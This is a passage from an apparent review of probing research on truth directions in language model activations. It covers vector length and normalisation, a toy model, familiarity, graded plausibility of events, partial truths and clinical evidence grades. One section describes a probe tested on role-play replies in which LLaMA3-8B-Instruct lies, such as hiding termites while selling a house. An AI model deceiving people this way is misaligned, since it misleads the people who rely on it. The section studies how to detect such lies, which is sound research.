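Doubling the vector (3, 4) to (6, 8) doubles its projection onto θ from 3 to 6 but leaves its angle to θ at 53 degrees. Doubling (−3, 4) moves its projection from −3 to −6. Lengthening a vector therefore moves a true statement further to the true side and a false statement further to the false side, as rising confidence would on the graded reading. Ranking statements by projection can also give a different order from ranking them by angle. For example, (6, 8) has a larger projection than (4, 3), but (4, 3) is closer in angle to θ.

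Real activations complicate this because they often have a large component in common, which many probes remove by subtracting the average activation. Suppose a true statement projects to 10.5 and a false one to 9.5, with an average of 10. After the subtraction they are at +0.5 and −0.5. If both vectors were 5 per cent longer, they would project to 11.025 and 9.975, and so end up at +1.025 and −0.025. Both have moved towards the true side, and the false statement is now almost at the midpoint. If they were 5 per cent shorter, the true statement would be almost at the midpoint instead. A small difference in length could then look like a bias towards believing statements about familiar things. (If the common component pointed the other way, the bias would be towards disbelief.)

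Common ways of preparing activations don't rule this out. Marks and Tegmark, and Burns and colleagues, subtract averages, which doesn't make the vectors equally long. Dies, Maynard and colleagues standardise their activations, which normally means giving each component a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the data. That stops components with large values from dominating the fit, but one statement's vector can still be twice as long as another's. In Haller and colleagues' published code, the linear probe applies its weights to the unmodified activation.

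Language models do normalise their own activations. In most current ones, each layer works from a rescaled copy of the incoming vector. A common version, leaving out some learned weights, is

RMSNorm(h) = √d · h / |h|

where d is the number of components and |h| is the length. Doubling h leaves this copy unchanged, so the layer computes the same thing from it. This is a reason to prefer the length-corrected projection when asking what the next layer can use. It doesn't make the original length irrelevant, because whatever the layer adds will change a long vector's direction less than a short one's.

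### A toy model in which length becomes truth

Layer normalisation, which rescales activations inside a model, can create a truth direction. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues trained a model with one attention layer on sequences of two subjects, each followed by an attribute, such as "France, Paris, Italy, Rome". Both attributes are correct in a fixed share of the sequences and random in the rest.

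With a very large number of possible attributes, the benefit of recognising which kind of sequence it is approaches

H(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

where ρ is the share of correct sequences. Using natural logarithms, this is 0.69 when half the sequences are correct and 0.06 when 99 per cent are.

In the simplest version, every token has its own direction in activation space, and the attention layer gives equal weight to all the tokens so far. Training leads to the following mechanism. When the layer processes "France", it subtracts the vector for France and adds an output vector for the attribute it has memorised, Paris. When it processes an attribute, it adds the vector for the subject to which that attribute belongs and subtracts the attribute's own output vector. The two pairs "France, Paris" and "France, Rome" therefore give

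France, Paris: −France + Paris + France − Paris = 0

France, Rome: −France + Paris + Italy − Rome

The correct pair cancels out, while the incorrect one leaves four terms behind. At the attribute, the activation also contains two components of length 1 that do not depend on whether the pair is correct. One identifies the attribute and the other marks its place in the sequence. If s is the strength of the memorised association, each leftover term has length s/2, because attention averages over two tokens. The squared lengths are then

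true: 2

false: 2 + 4(s/2)² = 2 + s²

False pairs have longer vectors, but at this stage no linear probe can separate them from true ones. The activations for "France, Paris" and "Italy, Rome" have the same sum as those for "France, Rome" and "Italy, Paris", so no weighted sum of components can put both true pairs above a threshold and both false pairs below it.

Layer normalisation then divides each activation by its length. The component that marks the place in the sequence was 1 in every case, and it becomes 1/√2 for true pairs and 1/√(2 + s²) for false ones. A probe can now separate them along that component, even though it originally held no information about truth. The projection onto this truth direction is exactly one divided by the length that the vector had before normalisation. (The published proof leaves out the averaging over two tokens when it calculates these lengths, which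 makes the gap larger but doesn't change which group has longer vectors.)

The division also affects the next prediction. After a true pair the vector is shorter, so normalisation enlarges the score for the second subject's memorised attribute and the model predicts it more confidently. After a false pair, the first subject's attribute gets the same score as the second's. The vector's length therefore controls the model's confidence in the next attribute, which is different from its confidence that the first pair was true.

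Ravfogel and colleagues make no explicit prediction for facts the model hasn't memorised. In their construction every fact has the same strength, but the equations give an answer if strength can vary from fact to fact:

| Strength s | Position of true pair | Position of false pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (not memorised) | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.41 |

With no memorised association, there is nothing to cancel and nothing left over, so true and false pairs both have the same position as memorised truths, rather than one midway between true and false. As the association gets stronger, false pairs move away while true pairs stay where they are, so the axis would be graded only on the false side. A well-known subject paired with an attribute absent from the model's training data would leave two terms instead of four and, with s = 1, end up at 0.63, between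 the true and false groups. An experimenter could look for this pattern by pairing real and invented names.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to real models. When Ravfogel and colleagues trained all the parameters, including the token vectors, the model memorised its facts within the first 1,000 batches but encoded truth linearly only after about 7,500. A probe still separated true from false only after normalisation. They also examined versions of Pythia-6.9B, an ordinary language model, saved during training, using statements that came after either true or false ones. Between steps 1,000 and 143,000, the share of statements that it completed correctly rose from under 1 per cent to 87.5 per cent, and the AUROC of a probe for whether the preceding statements were true rose from 0.47 to 0.83.

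That fits the idea that a model has to memorise facts before it can represent their truth, although both figures are averages and don't show whether the better-memorised facts were better separated. But in Pythia the researchers found no evidence that layer normalisation creates the separation, which built up gradually over many layers. The toy model proves that a truth direction can arise from vector length, but there is little reason so far to think that truth directions in large models arise this way.

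### Does length follow familiarity or certainty?

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that the vector's length tracks how familiar the name is. They asked LLaMA-3-8B and another model to complete more than 12,000 factual sentences and sorted the mistakes into two kinds. "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago" is an associated error, because the model strongly associates Obama with Chicago. "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of Portland" is an unassociated error if the answer depends little on anything the model has learned about her. To tell the two kinds apart, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the model's prediction changed.

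In LLaMA-3-8B, the activations for the subject's name were about as long in associated errors as in correct answers. In unassociated errors they were shorter in nearly all layers, by about 5 per cent in layers 10 to 15. Unassociated errors were also more common for obscure subjects, making up 94 per cent of answers about the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views and 34 per cent of answers about those with the most. Length therefore seems to track whether the model has learned something about the subject, not whether its answer is right.

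Cheang and colleagues measured length at the name, so their result doesn't show that the activation at the end of a complete statement is longer when the subject is famous. They also did not project anything onto a truth direction. A 5 per cent difference in length would have little effect if position scaled with length, since it would turn a projection of 2.0 into 1.9. It would matter more if the activations shared a large common component along the direction, as in the example with projections near 10.

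Existing methods for detecting errors from internal states had an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93 on unassociated errors in LLaMA, but only 0.48 to 0.69 on associated ones. These methods may detect familiarity instead of truth. But a model might also be quite confident in an associated error, such as that Obama was born in Chicago, and a direction that tracked confidence would then put the error among the truths too. Deciding between these explanations would require measuring the model's confidence in each answer.

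Dividing by length would not remove all traces of familiarity either. The dispersion measures in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, as usually defined, don't change if every value in the activation doubles, yet they separated famous from invented people and places with an AUROC of at least 0.95 in models of every size. This included the smallest model, which answered none of the 42 questions about famous athletes fully correctly under the strictest marking. Familiarity is evidently reflected in the pattern of an activation, and perhaps also in its length. The paper also warns that a handful of neurons can have values orders of magnitude larger than the rest and largely unrelated to the input. If such values dominate the length, dividing by it could do little to correct for familiarity.

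The evidence linking vector length to certainty is more limited. *Distributionally Robust Recurrent Decoders with Random Network Distillation* (2021) reports a correlation of −0.58 between vector length and the entropy of the next-word prediction in a recurrent network, an older design that carries a single vector from word to word. Longer vectors therefore went with more certain predictions. But as the network reads more text, the vector grows and the next word becomes easier to predict, so the correlation may only reflect how much text came before. Certainty about the next word is also different from certainty that a statement is true.

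No study seems to have directly compared the length of an activation, its projection onto a truth direction and the model's confidence in the same statements. An experimenter could fit the direction on real places only, freeze it, and then score the fictional statements "Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean" and "Bikini Bottom is in the Alps", along with the same two claims about Eustapor, with and without dividing by the activation's length. If familiarity determines position, both claims about Bikini Bottom should differ from both claims about Eustapor in the same way. If dividing by length removed that difference, that would suggest length caused it. If the first claim about Bikini Bottom scored like a true statement and the second like a false one, familiarity with the name couldn't explain the gap between them, though the direction might then be tracking what is true in the story.

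## Probable, improbable, impossible and nonsensical events

Statements about Staakess and Bikini Bottom differ from ordinary ones both in the names they contain and in how much a model could know about them. Descriptions of unlikely events avoid this problem because they can use only common words. For example, "Someone chilled a drink using snow" describes an event between the ordinary and the impossible. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2026) found directions that separate ordinary, unlikely, impossible and nonsensical events, and people tended to disagree about the sentences that fell between the groups. This is the best evidence so far that an intermediate position can be meaningful, though it may not represent confidence.

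### A direction for each pair of categories

The study uses four categories:

| Category | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | Possible and commonplace | Chilling a drink using ice |
| Improbable | Possible but not commonplace | Chilling a drink using snow |
| Impossible | Breaks a law of nature | Chilling a drink using fire |
| Inconceivable | Makes no sense in any possible world | Chilling a drink using yesterday |

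The sentences come from Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Shades of Zero*, who wrote 70 openings, such as "baking a cake inside", and gave each one an ending from every category. For each pair of categories, Lepori and colleagues subtracted the activation for one version of a sentence from the activation for the other, and averaged over the openings:

v = average of (r⁺ − r⁻)

Here r⁺ and r⁻ are the activations at the full stops of the two versions. The result is a difference of means, and because the sentences are matched, anything that depends only on the opening cancels out. The four categories form six pairs, so each model has six difference vectors. For each pair, Lepori and colleagues chose the layer where the vector did best on openings they had not used to compute it.

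The test of a vector was whether, in a new pair of matched sentences, the one from the r⁺ category had the larger projection. A vector could pass this test even if every sentence about cakes had a larger projection than every sentence about drinks. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that all events share one scale.

The 11 models come from the GPT-2, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families and have up to 13 billion parameters. Results were mixed for models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. In the larger models, the difference vectors matched or beat sentence probability in every comparison possible with three other datasets. Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026), a press release about the study, gives an accuracy of roughly 85 per cent for distinguishing similar categories such as improbable and impossible, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

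Sentence probability can rank an absurd sentence above a merely unlikely one when the absurd sentence contains a word that suits the topic. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) found that every model they tested did worse than chance under some conditions. The models gave a higher probability to a car getting a parking ticket from "the brake" than from "the explorer". The difference vectors remained reliable on pairs of this kind, so they can't simply be measuring text probability.

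### Sentences that people disagree about

Hu and colleagues asked 149 people to sort the events into the four categories, with "nonsense" as the label for inconceivable ones. About 37 people judged each sentence. The last column of this table gives the entropy of all the answers in a category, which is 0 if everyone agrees and 0.69 for an even split between two answers.

| Intended category | People who chose it | Main other answers | Entropy |
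|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | 96% | 4% in total | 0.2 |
| Improbable | 55% | Probable 36%, impossible 7% | 1.0 |
| Impossible | 63% | Nonsense 24%, improbable 12% | 0.9 |
| Inconceivable | 83% | Impossible 16% | 0.5 |

Lepori and colleagues tested whether a sentence's position predicts how people's answers split. They projected each sentence onto three vectors (probable–improbable, improbable–impossible and impossible–inconceivable) to get three coordinates, x. A logistic regression then gave each answer k a score, wₖ·x + bₖ, and converted the scores into predicted shares pₖ with the formula that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used to combine their three classifiers. Lepori and colleagues chose the weights wₖ and constants bₖ to minimise −Σ qₖ log pₖ, where qₖ is the share of people who gave answer k. If people split evenly between improbable and impossible, this sum is smallest when the regression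 predicts the same even split. They predicted each sentence's split using weights fitted to all the other sentences, so that the regression was not tested on sentences it had already fitted.

Lepori and colleagues compared the predictions with the real answers using the correlation between predicted and actual shares, the mean squared error, and the correlation between predicted and actual entropies. They used the sentences from *Shades of Zero* and two other datasets, in which people chose between "possible" and "impossible" or between "total nonsense" and "not total nonsense". The difference vectors routinely did better than sentence probability, random directions and the main directions of variation in ordinary text. They published these fit statistics only as bar charts, without printed values.

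The entropy correlation is the most informative of the three. Suppose ten sentences lie exactly between the improbable and impossible groups, and everyone agrees that five are improbable and five are impossible. The regression would predict an even split for all ten, which matches the average but is wrong for every sentence. The predicted entropy would be 0.69 for each sentence, while the actual entropy would be 0. The entropy correlation can be high only if people are divided on the sentences that lie between the groups.

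Some of that correlation could still come from the categories themselves. People disagreed far more about improbable events than about probable ones, so a method that only recognised the category would predict much of the difference in entropy. This is a real concern because, when Lepori and colleagues removed one coordinate at a time, the entropy correlation depended most on the probable–improbable one, which separates the category with the least disagreement from the one with the most. Correlating the entropies within each category would show whether position predicts anything beyond the category.

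There is also some circularity in the results for the sentences from *Shades of Zero*, because Lepori and colleagues calculated the final vectors from all of them. Leaving a sentence out of the regression doesn't remove it from the vectors. The other two datasets avoid this problem, and one of them supplies the most striking examples. In it, adults judged whether events were possible. These are the predictions for Gemma-2-9B:

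| Someone is about to… | People answering "possible" | Predicted from difference vectors | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| clean a road | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| clean a cloud | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| stay awake for 5 days | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| stay awake for 5 years | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

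The three sentences about staying awake differ by one word, and sentence probability barely distinguishes them. Because there are only two possible answers, the log-odds of the prediction is a weighted sum of the three projections plus a constant, so it gives each sentence a position along a line. The positions are 2.75 for five hours, 0.71 for five days and −1.10 for five years, which puts five days close to halfway between the other two. The vectors came from clear-cut categories in a different dataset and were not fitted to place uncertain cases in the middle.

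These are only a few example sentences from one model. The position could also follow the length of time, since days fall between hours and years. Sentences in which a longer time is more plausible would test this. Staying married for five years is more ordinary than for five hours, so the order should reverse if position follows plausibility rather than length.

The models' percentages come from the regression, whose weights the researchers fitted to people's answers, so the human data determine which position in a model counts as 50 per cent. This affects how to interpret a statement in the Brown release by Michael Lepori, who led the study, that when people split evenly, the models "were assigning roughly 50% probability as well". The release gives the example of cleaning a floor with a hat, which some people might call impossible and others merely unlikely.

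### Where improbable events fall

If likelihood is graded along one direction, improbable events should lie partway along the vector from probable to impossible. Lepori and colleagues calculated that vector and used it to classify sentences, but they don't report where improbable events fall on it. For the comparison with humans, they used the vectors between neighbouring categories instead.

Even a midway average wouldn't settle the matter. Let P, M and I be the average activations for probable, improbable and impossible events at one layer. The position of the improbable average, as a fraction of the way from impossible to probable, is

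f = (M − I)·(P − I) / |P − I|²

With I at (0, 0) and P at (2, 0), an improbable average at (1, 0) gives f = 0.5. An average at (1, 1) gives the same value, although it lies well off the line between I and P. The first would suit the graded reading, while the second would suit the separate-axis reading, in which unusual events are shifted along an axis of their own. Telling the two readings apart therefore requires the distance from the line as well as f.

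The order in which models come to distinguish these groups is some indirect evidence that improbable events lie between probable and impossible ones. As models get larger, as training continues and as activations pass through the layers, the probable–impossible distinction appears first, then the probable–improbable one, and finally the improbable–impossible one. This order fits because the groups furthest apart are usually the easiest to separate. However, the same order could appear if the groups formed a triangle instead of a line, with its longest side running from probable to impossible.

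Another result suggests that one line isn't enough to represent all four categories. Removing any one of the three projections made predictions for the *Shades of Zero* sentences significantly worse, by both correlation and squared error. If the categories lay along a single line, the three projections would be largely redundant. However, the vectors may come from different layers, so each could improve the predictions even if the categories lay along one line within every layer.

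Lepori and colleagues also added the vectors to activations while two models completed 30 sentences. For "Someone fixed the car with a", steering Gemma-2-2B towards improbable produced endings such as "rubber band", and steering it towards impossible produced "new car" and "broken mirror". The unsteered models assigned progressively lower probabilities to the endings from improbable to impossible to inconceivable. But each category had its own vector. As with Marks and Tegmark's intervention, adding increasing amounts of a single vector, here the probable–impossible one, would be a better test of grading.

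### Equally unlikely but still separate

*Shades of Zero* offers a sharper test of whether these vectors measure likelihood alone. Hu and colleagues asked another 50 people to rate how likely someone was to do each thing, on a slider from 0 ("extremely unlikely") to 100 ("extremely likely"). The average ratings were 92.2 for probable events, 45.6 for improbable, 5.0 for impossible and 4.2 for inconceivable.

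The ratings for impossible and inconceivable events were statistically indistinguishable. After adjustment for how likely people found each opening, the largest gap between their cumulative distributions was 0.04 (p = 0.37), so a single cut-off would sort at most 52 per cent of the ratings correctly if there were equally many of each kind. Yet people readily told the two categories apart in the sorting task, and the models' activations separate inconceivable events from the rest before they separate any other categories. If people's ratings capture likelihood, at least the impossible–inconceivable vector must encode something other than likelihood.

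The slider may have been too coarse to distinguish impossible events from inconceivable ones. Hu and colleagues consider whether people have a single graded notion of probability, on which an impossible event might have a probability of one in a million and an inconceivable event one in a trillion. Both would sit at the bottom of a 100-point slider. But their log-odds would be −13.8 and −27.6, so a direction that tracked log-odds would put them as far apart as even odds and one in a million. Hu and colleagues suggest that asking people to rank inconceivable events could reveal differences that don't show up on the slider.

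Correlations with other human ratings make this reply less convincing. Lepori and colleagues found that projections onto the probable–improbable vector correlated strongly with rated likelihood and less with the other ratings. The improbable–impossible vector correlated with several ratings, including likelihood, how easy a sentence is to imagine, whether it makes sense and whether it is grammatical. The impossible–inconceivable vector correlated mainly with how easy a sentence is to imagine and whether it brings physical objects or places to mind. These differences would be surprising if all three vectors measured likelihood at different points on one very long scale.

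The strong correlation with likelihood is weaker evidence of graded confidence than it seems, because the likelihood ratings cover the same sentences that define the vectors. The gap between probable and improbable events would produce an overall correlation even if there were none within either category.

The impossible–inconceivable vector may not capture inconceivability in general either. Hu and colleagues made their inconceivable endings by putting abstract words, such as "a sigh", "a number" or "applause", where the sentence needs a physical thing. A direction for abstract words would also separate these from endings like "a freezer" and "a leaf". None of the other datasets contains both impossible and inconceivable events, so the vector was tested only on sentences built this way. A simple control would be "Someone ended the conversation with a sigh", which describes an ordinary event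 but ends in an abstract word. If it projected towards the inconceivable end, the vector would be tracking the type of word.

Truth directions need the same kind of test. A model's credence should be close to 0 in both "Paris is in Germany" and "Paris is in Tuesday". If sensible and nonsensical statements like these project to clearly different positions even when the model is equally certain they are false, position on the false side reflects more than credence. Most truth datasets contain only sensible falsehoods, so they can't be used to detect this.

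### Plausible events and true statements

The event study makes a graded truth direction more credible, because it suggests that a direction fitted on clear-cut groups can give ambiguous cases intermediate positions. Models could represent truth in the same graded way they seem to represent plausibility. Kauf et al. (2023) had found that plausibility is an organising dimension in the representations of earlier language models, so a truth direction might also pick up some plausibility by accident.

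But the plausibility of a kind of event is different from the truth of a claim. "Someone chilled a drink using snow" is almost certainly true, because somebody must have done it at some time. It should sit close to the sentence about ice on a direction that tracks credence, but somewhere between the sentences about ice and fire on one that tracks plausibility. Specific facts separate the two properties even more clearly. "A man walked along a wire between New York's Twin Towers in 1974" is a well-known fact, though the event is very improbable. "Napoleon died in Paris" describes an ordinary event but is false, since he died on Saint Helena. Scoring many improbable truths and plausible falsehoods would show how much a truth direction tracks plausibility instead of truth.

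Human disagreement is also an imperfect measure of a model's uncertainty, because people can disagree when they know different things or use words differently. Hu and colleagues attribute some of the confusion between "probable" and "improbable" to the vagueness of "improbable" and to differences in people's experience. A model could be certain about how an event would turn out and still represent it as a borderline case of "improbable". It could also be unsure about an obscure fact on which every expert agrees.

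One example is the sentence about staying awake for five days. Randy Gardner stayed awake for 11 days in the winter of 1963–64, so five days is clearly possible, and a model that has learned about him should be nearly certain of it. Yet the sentence's projection in Gemma-2-9B is about halfway between the clear cases, in line with people's divided answers. The model may be unsure, or the position may reflect how extraordinary the event is. Asking the model the same question 100 times would help distinguish these explanations. If it answered "possible" 99 times, the intermediate position would match human opinion but not the model's confidence.

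## Claims that are partly true or weakly supported

A claim can be partly true even when nobody is unsure about it. "Paris is in France and Denver is in Vietnam" is half right, but a model that knows where both cities are should be certain that the whole sentence is false. Other claims have weak support, such as a recommendation for a treatment that only one small trial has tested. A statement could be midway along a truth direction because of its degree of truth (how much of it is correct), the strength of the evidence for it, or the model's credence in it.

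Strong evidence can justify a low credence. If several large trials find that a drug has no effect, a well-informed model should have a credence near 0 in the claim that the drug works. If the only evidence is one poor trial, the credence should stay close to what it was before the trial.

### One truth and one falsehood

Suppose a model has a credence of 0.99 in "Paris is in France" and 0.01 in "Denver is in Vietnam". A conjunction can't be more probable than its least probable part, so the model's credence in their conjunction should be at most 0.01. *A Theory of Partial Truth for Scientific Statements* (2026) instead averages the parts if they are independent and equally relevant. A conjunction with one false part out of n therefore scores 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two parts and 0.9 for ten.

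The two measures also differ when the model is unsure of each part. If its credence in each of ten independent claims is 0.9, its credence that all ten are true should be 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, but the expected share of true claims is still 0.9.

To find out which measure a truth direction follows, an experimenter could join the same two parts with "or". These are the values for independent parts, with a credence of 0.99 in each true part and 0.01 in each false one:

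| True parts | Share true | Credence in "A and B" | Log-odds | Credence in "A or B" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 0.98 | 3.9 | 0.9999 | 9.2 |
| One | 0.5 | 0.0099 | −4.6 | 0.9901 | 4.6 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.0001 | −9.2 | 0.02 | −3.9 |

Conjunctions with one true part would lie between those with none and those with two if position followed either the share of true parts or the log-odds of credence, so finding them there doesn't show which one it follows. Log-odds would put them about a third of the way from "neither" to "both". Comparing "and" with "or" separates the two explanations, because sentences with one true part have the same share of truth in both cases, but their credence is low with "and" and high with "or".

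### Conjunctions and disjunctions in probing studies

The sentences for this test already exist. Marks and Tegmark wrote conjunctions and disjunctions about cities, and Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, added five more topics. For the conjunctions, they made each part true with probability 1/√2, or about 0.71, so that half of the conjunctions would be true. About 41 per cent of the conjunctions therefore have one true part and 9 per cent have none, so about 83 per cent of the false conjunctions have one true part.

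However, no study seems to have reported the positions of these two kinds of false conjunction separately. The published results compare true conjunctions with all false ones, which can't distinguish credence from partial truth. Suppose a conjunction's position were just the average of its parts' positions, and conjunctions with two, one or no true parts centred on +2, 0 or −2 respectively. With a variance of 1 in each group, the AUROC for true against false conjunctions would be 0.93. A high AUROC could therefore result from averaging alone, even if the probe didn't capture the meaning of "and".

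Accuracy with a fixed dividing line would be more informative. If the line were at 0, half of the conjunctions with one true part would land on the true side, and overall accuracy would be only 78 per cent. But dividing lines transfer poorly between datasets. In one test, Bürger and colleagues found about 200 misclassified city statements, all of them false, even though the truth direction separated the true ones from the false ones perfectly. The errors arose because all the city statements had shifted relative to the line. Experimenters should therefore compare the position of a half-true conjunction with those of other conjunctions, not with a midpoint taken from simple sentences.

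Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained four kinds of probe on single statements in Llama-3.1-8B. All four did better than chance on conjunctions and disjunctions, but they did notably better on conjunctions than on disjunctions about animal classes, chemical symbols and Spanish words. Bao and colleagues suggest that disjunctions may be harder for the model to interpret. If so, the model's confidence in them might be lower, and if position encodes graded confidence, they would sit closer to the middle of the truth direction. The AUROC scores don't show whether they do.

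In most topics, the disjunctions offer two competing answers, such as that the Spanish word "carne" means either "meat" or "seven". Every true disjunction of this kind has exactly one true part, and so do most of the false conjunctions. An experimenter could apply one frozen truth direction to both these true disjunctions and those false conjunctions. The collection of general scientific facts would be the best place to start, because it contains every combination of true and false parts for both "and" and "or".

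Bürger and colleagues fitted their truth direction in a way that rules out intermediate truth. They approximate each activation as

activation ≈ topic average + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

where t_G is the general truth direction and t_P is a direction that reverses for negated statements. The number p is +1 for ordinary statements and −1 for negated ones, and τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. Since τ has only two values, any difference between half-true and wholly false statements ends up in the error of the approximation.

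One of their results hints that such a difference might exist. After they removed both directions from the activations, probes trained on city statements and their negations failed on other topics. When they added conjunctions to the training data, the probes could again separate true from false conjunctions and disjunctions on those topics. Compound statements therefore seem to have some further linear structure, which might encode how many parts are true. But this structure accounts for little of the variance and could equally well reflect how the sentences combine their parts.

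A statement's position along the truth direction could also depend on the layer. Marks and Tegmark found that true and false conjunctions separate in later layers than simple statements do. At an early layer, the activation might hold an average of the two parts before the model has applied the word "and". A conjunction with one true part and one false part could then start midway along the truth direction and move to the false side in later layers.

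Poulis and colleagues used statements that can be nearly true in another sense. "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" is false whether one or all five of the listed cities are in Germany, but it is closer to true when only one is. Their labels don't distinguish these cases. Even if near misses did lie closer to the true statements, that could reflect lower confidence that they are false, because a model that sometimes miscounts by one should be less sure about them.

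### Half-true claims

Fact-checkers use labels between true and false. *Recon, Answer, Verify* (2025) lists the definitions used by the American fact-checking site PolitiFact. A "half true" claim is partly accurate but omits important details or takes things out of context, and a "mostly false" one has an element of truth but leaves out critical facts. These labels measure how misleading a claim is. A claim that is literally correct but omits important details could therefore be rated "half true" even if a model's credence in what it literally asserts is close to 1.

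*Beware of deception* (2023) cites a television advertisement claiming that the politician Rick Scott cut education to pay for corporate tax breaks. Fact-checkers rated the claim half true, partly because it was unclear whether the education cuts and tax cuts were connected. A model could have low confidence about that connection, or high confidence that the advertisement overstated it.

Both papers classify the text of claims and evidence. No published study seems to have projected activations for fact-checked claims onto a truth direction and compared their positions with the graded labels. Such a test could use the LIAR-PLUS collection, which has more than 12,000 PolitiFact statements in six categories.

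The nearest thing to a direct test is a small experiment by Bürger and colleagues. They put LLaMA3-8B-Instruct into role-playing scenarios, some of which gave it a reason to lie, and Bürger sorted its replies by hand. In one, an estate agent selling a house with hidden termites admits to "a minor issue with termites about a year ago". Bürger classed this half-truth as an ambiguous lie. The table gives the accuracy of TTPD, their probe, and of logistic regression:

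| Reply | Number | TTPD | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear truth | 55 | 97% | 91% |
| Ambiguous truth | 23 | 85% | 73% |
| Ambiguous lie | 18 | 59% | 68% |
| Clear lie | 49 | 91% | 57% |

TTPD did worse on the ambiguous replies but, as with Vicidomini's comparison, lower accuracy alone doesn't show that those replies lay nearer the middle. Logistic regression was more accurate on ambiguous lies than on clear ones, although its results varied a lot between training samples. The experiment had only 18 ambiguous lies and no published positions for them, which is too little evidence to support a graded scale.

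### Grades of clinical evidence

In medicine, expert panels grade how well the evidence supports a recommendation. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, tested whether these grades can be read from a model's activations. His preprint uses 45,134 clinical claims, of which 20,611 have one of four grades: high, moderate, low or very low. The 22 models have 0.6 to 70 billion parameters and include general, medical and reasoning models. The graded claims come from four sources:

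| Source | Graded claims | Basis of the grade | Median length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trialstreamer, a database of trial reports | 19,870 | Automated estimate of the trial's risk of bias, ranked against other trials | 22 words |
| Medical reversals, practices that a later trial overturned | 395 | Apparent support before the reversal | 130 words |
| CPSTF, a US panel on community health | 224 | The panel's finding | 15 words |
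| USPSTF, a US panel on preventive care | 122 | The panel's letter grade | 9 words |

Trialstreamer supplies 96 per cent of the graded claims. Tayebi Arasteh graded the top quarter of these claims moderate, the middle half low and the bottom quarter very low. So for most of the data, the grade records how one trial's methods rank among those of other trials, which is only loosely related to how much evidence exists for a claim.

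The grades are also inconsistent when the evidence is against a claim. When the CPSTF has strong evidence against a programme, the claim that the programme works gets a high grade. When the USPSTF recommends against a service, the corresponding claim gets a very low grade, the same as when there is too little evidence to judge. A model's credence should be near 0 when the evidence is against the claim and less extreme when there is too little evidence.

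To read the grade, Tayebi Arasteh trained a logistic classifier on the activation at each claim's last token. It gives a probability pₖ for each grade, and he combines these into an ordinal score:

s = 1·p₁ + 2·p₂ + 3·p₃ + 4·p₄

Here 1 and 4 are the ends of the scale. Probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3 give a score of 0.1 + 0.4 + 1.2 + 1.2 = 2.9. A middling score is ambiguous, since 2.5 could come from an even split between the two middle grades or between the two extreme ones.

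The ordinal score is not a position along a direction, so the study uses two other measures for geometry. The grade direction comes from ridge regression, which finds the weights w that best predict the grade g while keeping w short:

minimise Σ(gᵢ − w·hᵢ)² + λ|w|²

Tayebi Arasteh scaled every activation to the same length, then computed the truth direction as the difference between the mean activations for true and false claims. The scaling removes the effect of the norm on position along this direction.

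### Recovered grades and stated grades

The classifier did better than chance in every model. Its median AUROC, averaged over the four tasks of telling one grade from the rest, was 71.8 on a percentage scale where 50 is chance. The median rank correlation between the ordinal score and the real grade was 0.37, so the classifier ordered the claims modestly well.

When Tayebi Arasteh prompted the models to grade the claims, their median accuracy was 22.2 per cent without examples and 21.8 per cent with eight examples, both below the 25 per cent expected from random guessing. The classifier had a median accuracy of 47 per cent, and he concludes that the models contain information about evidence but their answers do not reflect this information.

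The gap in accuracy exaggerates the classifier's advantage. Of the 3,093 test claims, 1,501 have the grade "low", so a classifier that ignored the activations and always answered "low" would be right 48.5 per cent of the time. The trained classifier learned how common each grade was from thousands of examples, and the models did not. Rank correlations are a fairer comparison because knowing which grade is common doesn't improve them. The classifier still does better on this measure, since the models' stated grades correlated with the real grades at only −0.03 when the models were given no examples and 0.08 when they were given some.

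Even so, a model could assess evidence sensibly and still fail this test, because it would have to predict where an automated risk-of-bias estimate ranks among thousands of others, often from a sentence that doesn't name the trial. The poor stated grades therefore don't establish that the models have an internal estimate of how well supported a claim is that they fail to report.

### Words and sources

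Tayebi Arasteh tested whether wording alone could explain the results. A classifier that used only the frequencies of words and short letter sequences had an AUROC of 78.9, higher than the activation classifier achieved in any model. He also compared how often each method correctly ordered pairs of claims with different grades. The word-based score did so more often in all 22 models, by an average of 8 to 9 percentage points. He concludes that the signal comes largely from wording.

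Activations could still contain information that the words alone do not reveal, even though adding them to the word-based classifier lowered its AUROC by an average of 5.6 points. The classifier should not have got worse if it could ignore unhelpful inputs, so the drop suggests that it overfit, learning accidental patterns in its training claims. Overfitting might also explain why the smallest model gave the best results, because larger models usually have activations with more components, which makes overfitting easier.

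After Tayebi Arasteh removed the part of the ranking that wording could explain, the remaining correlation between the activation score and the grade was small, at 0.114. He reports that it was not significant in any of the models, which is puzzling because a correlation of that size would be highly significant in an ordinary test on 3,093 claims.

The source of a claim also explains part of the result. Training and testing the classifier within a single source sharply lowered the median AUROC, from 71.8 to 59.9. That is still above chance, so the classifier does more than identify the source.

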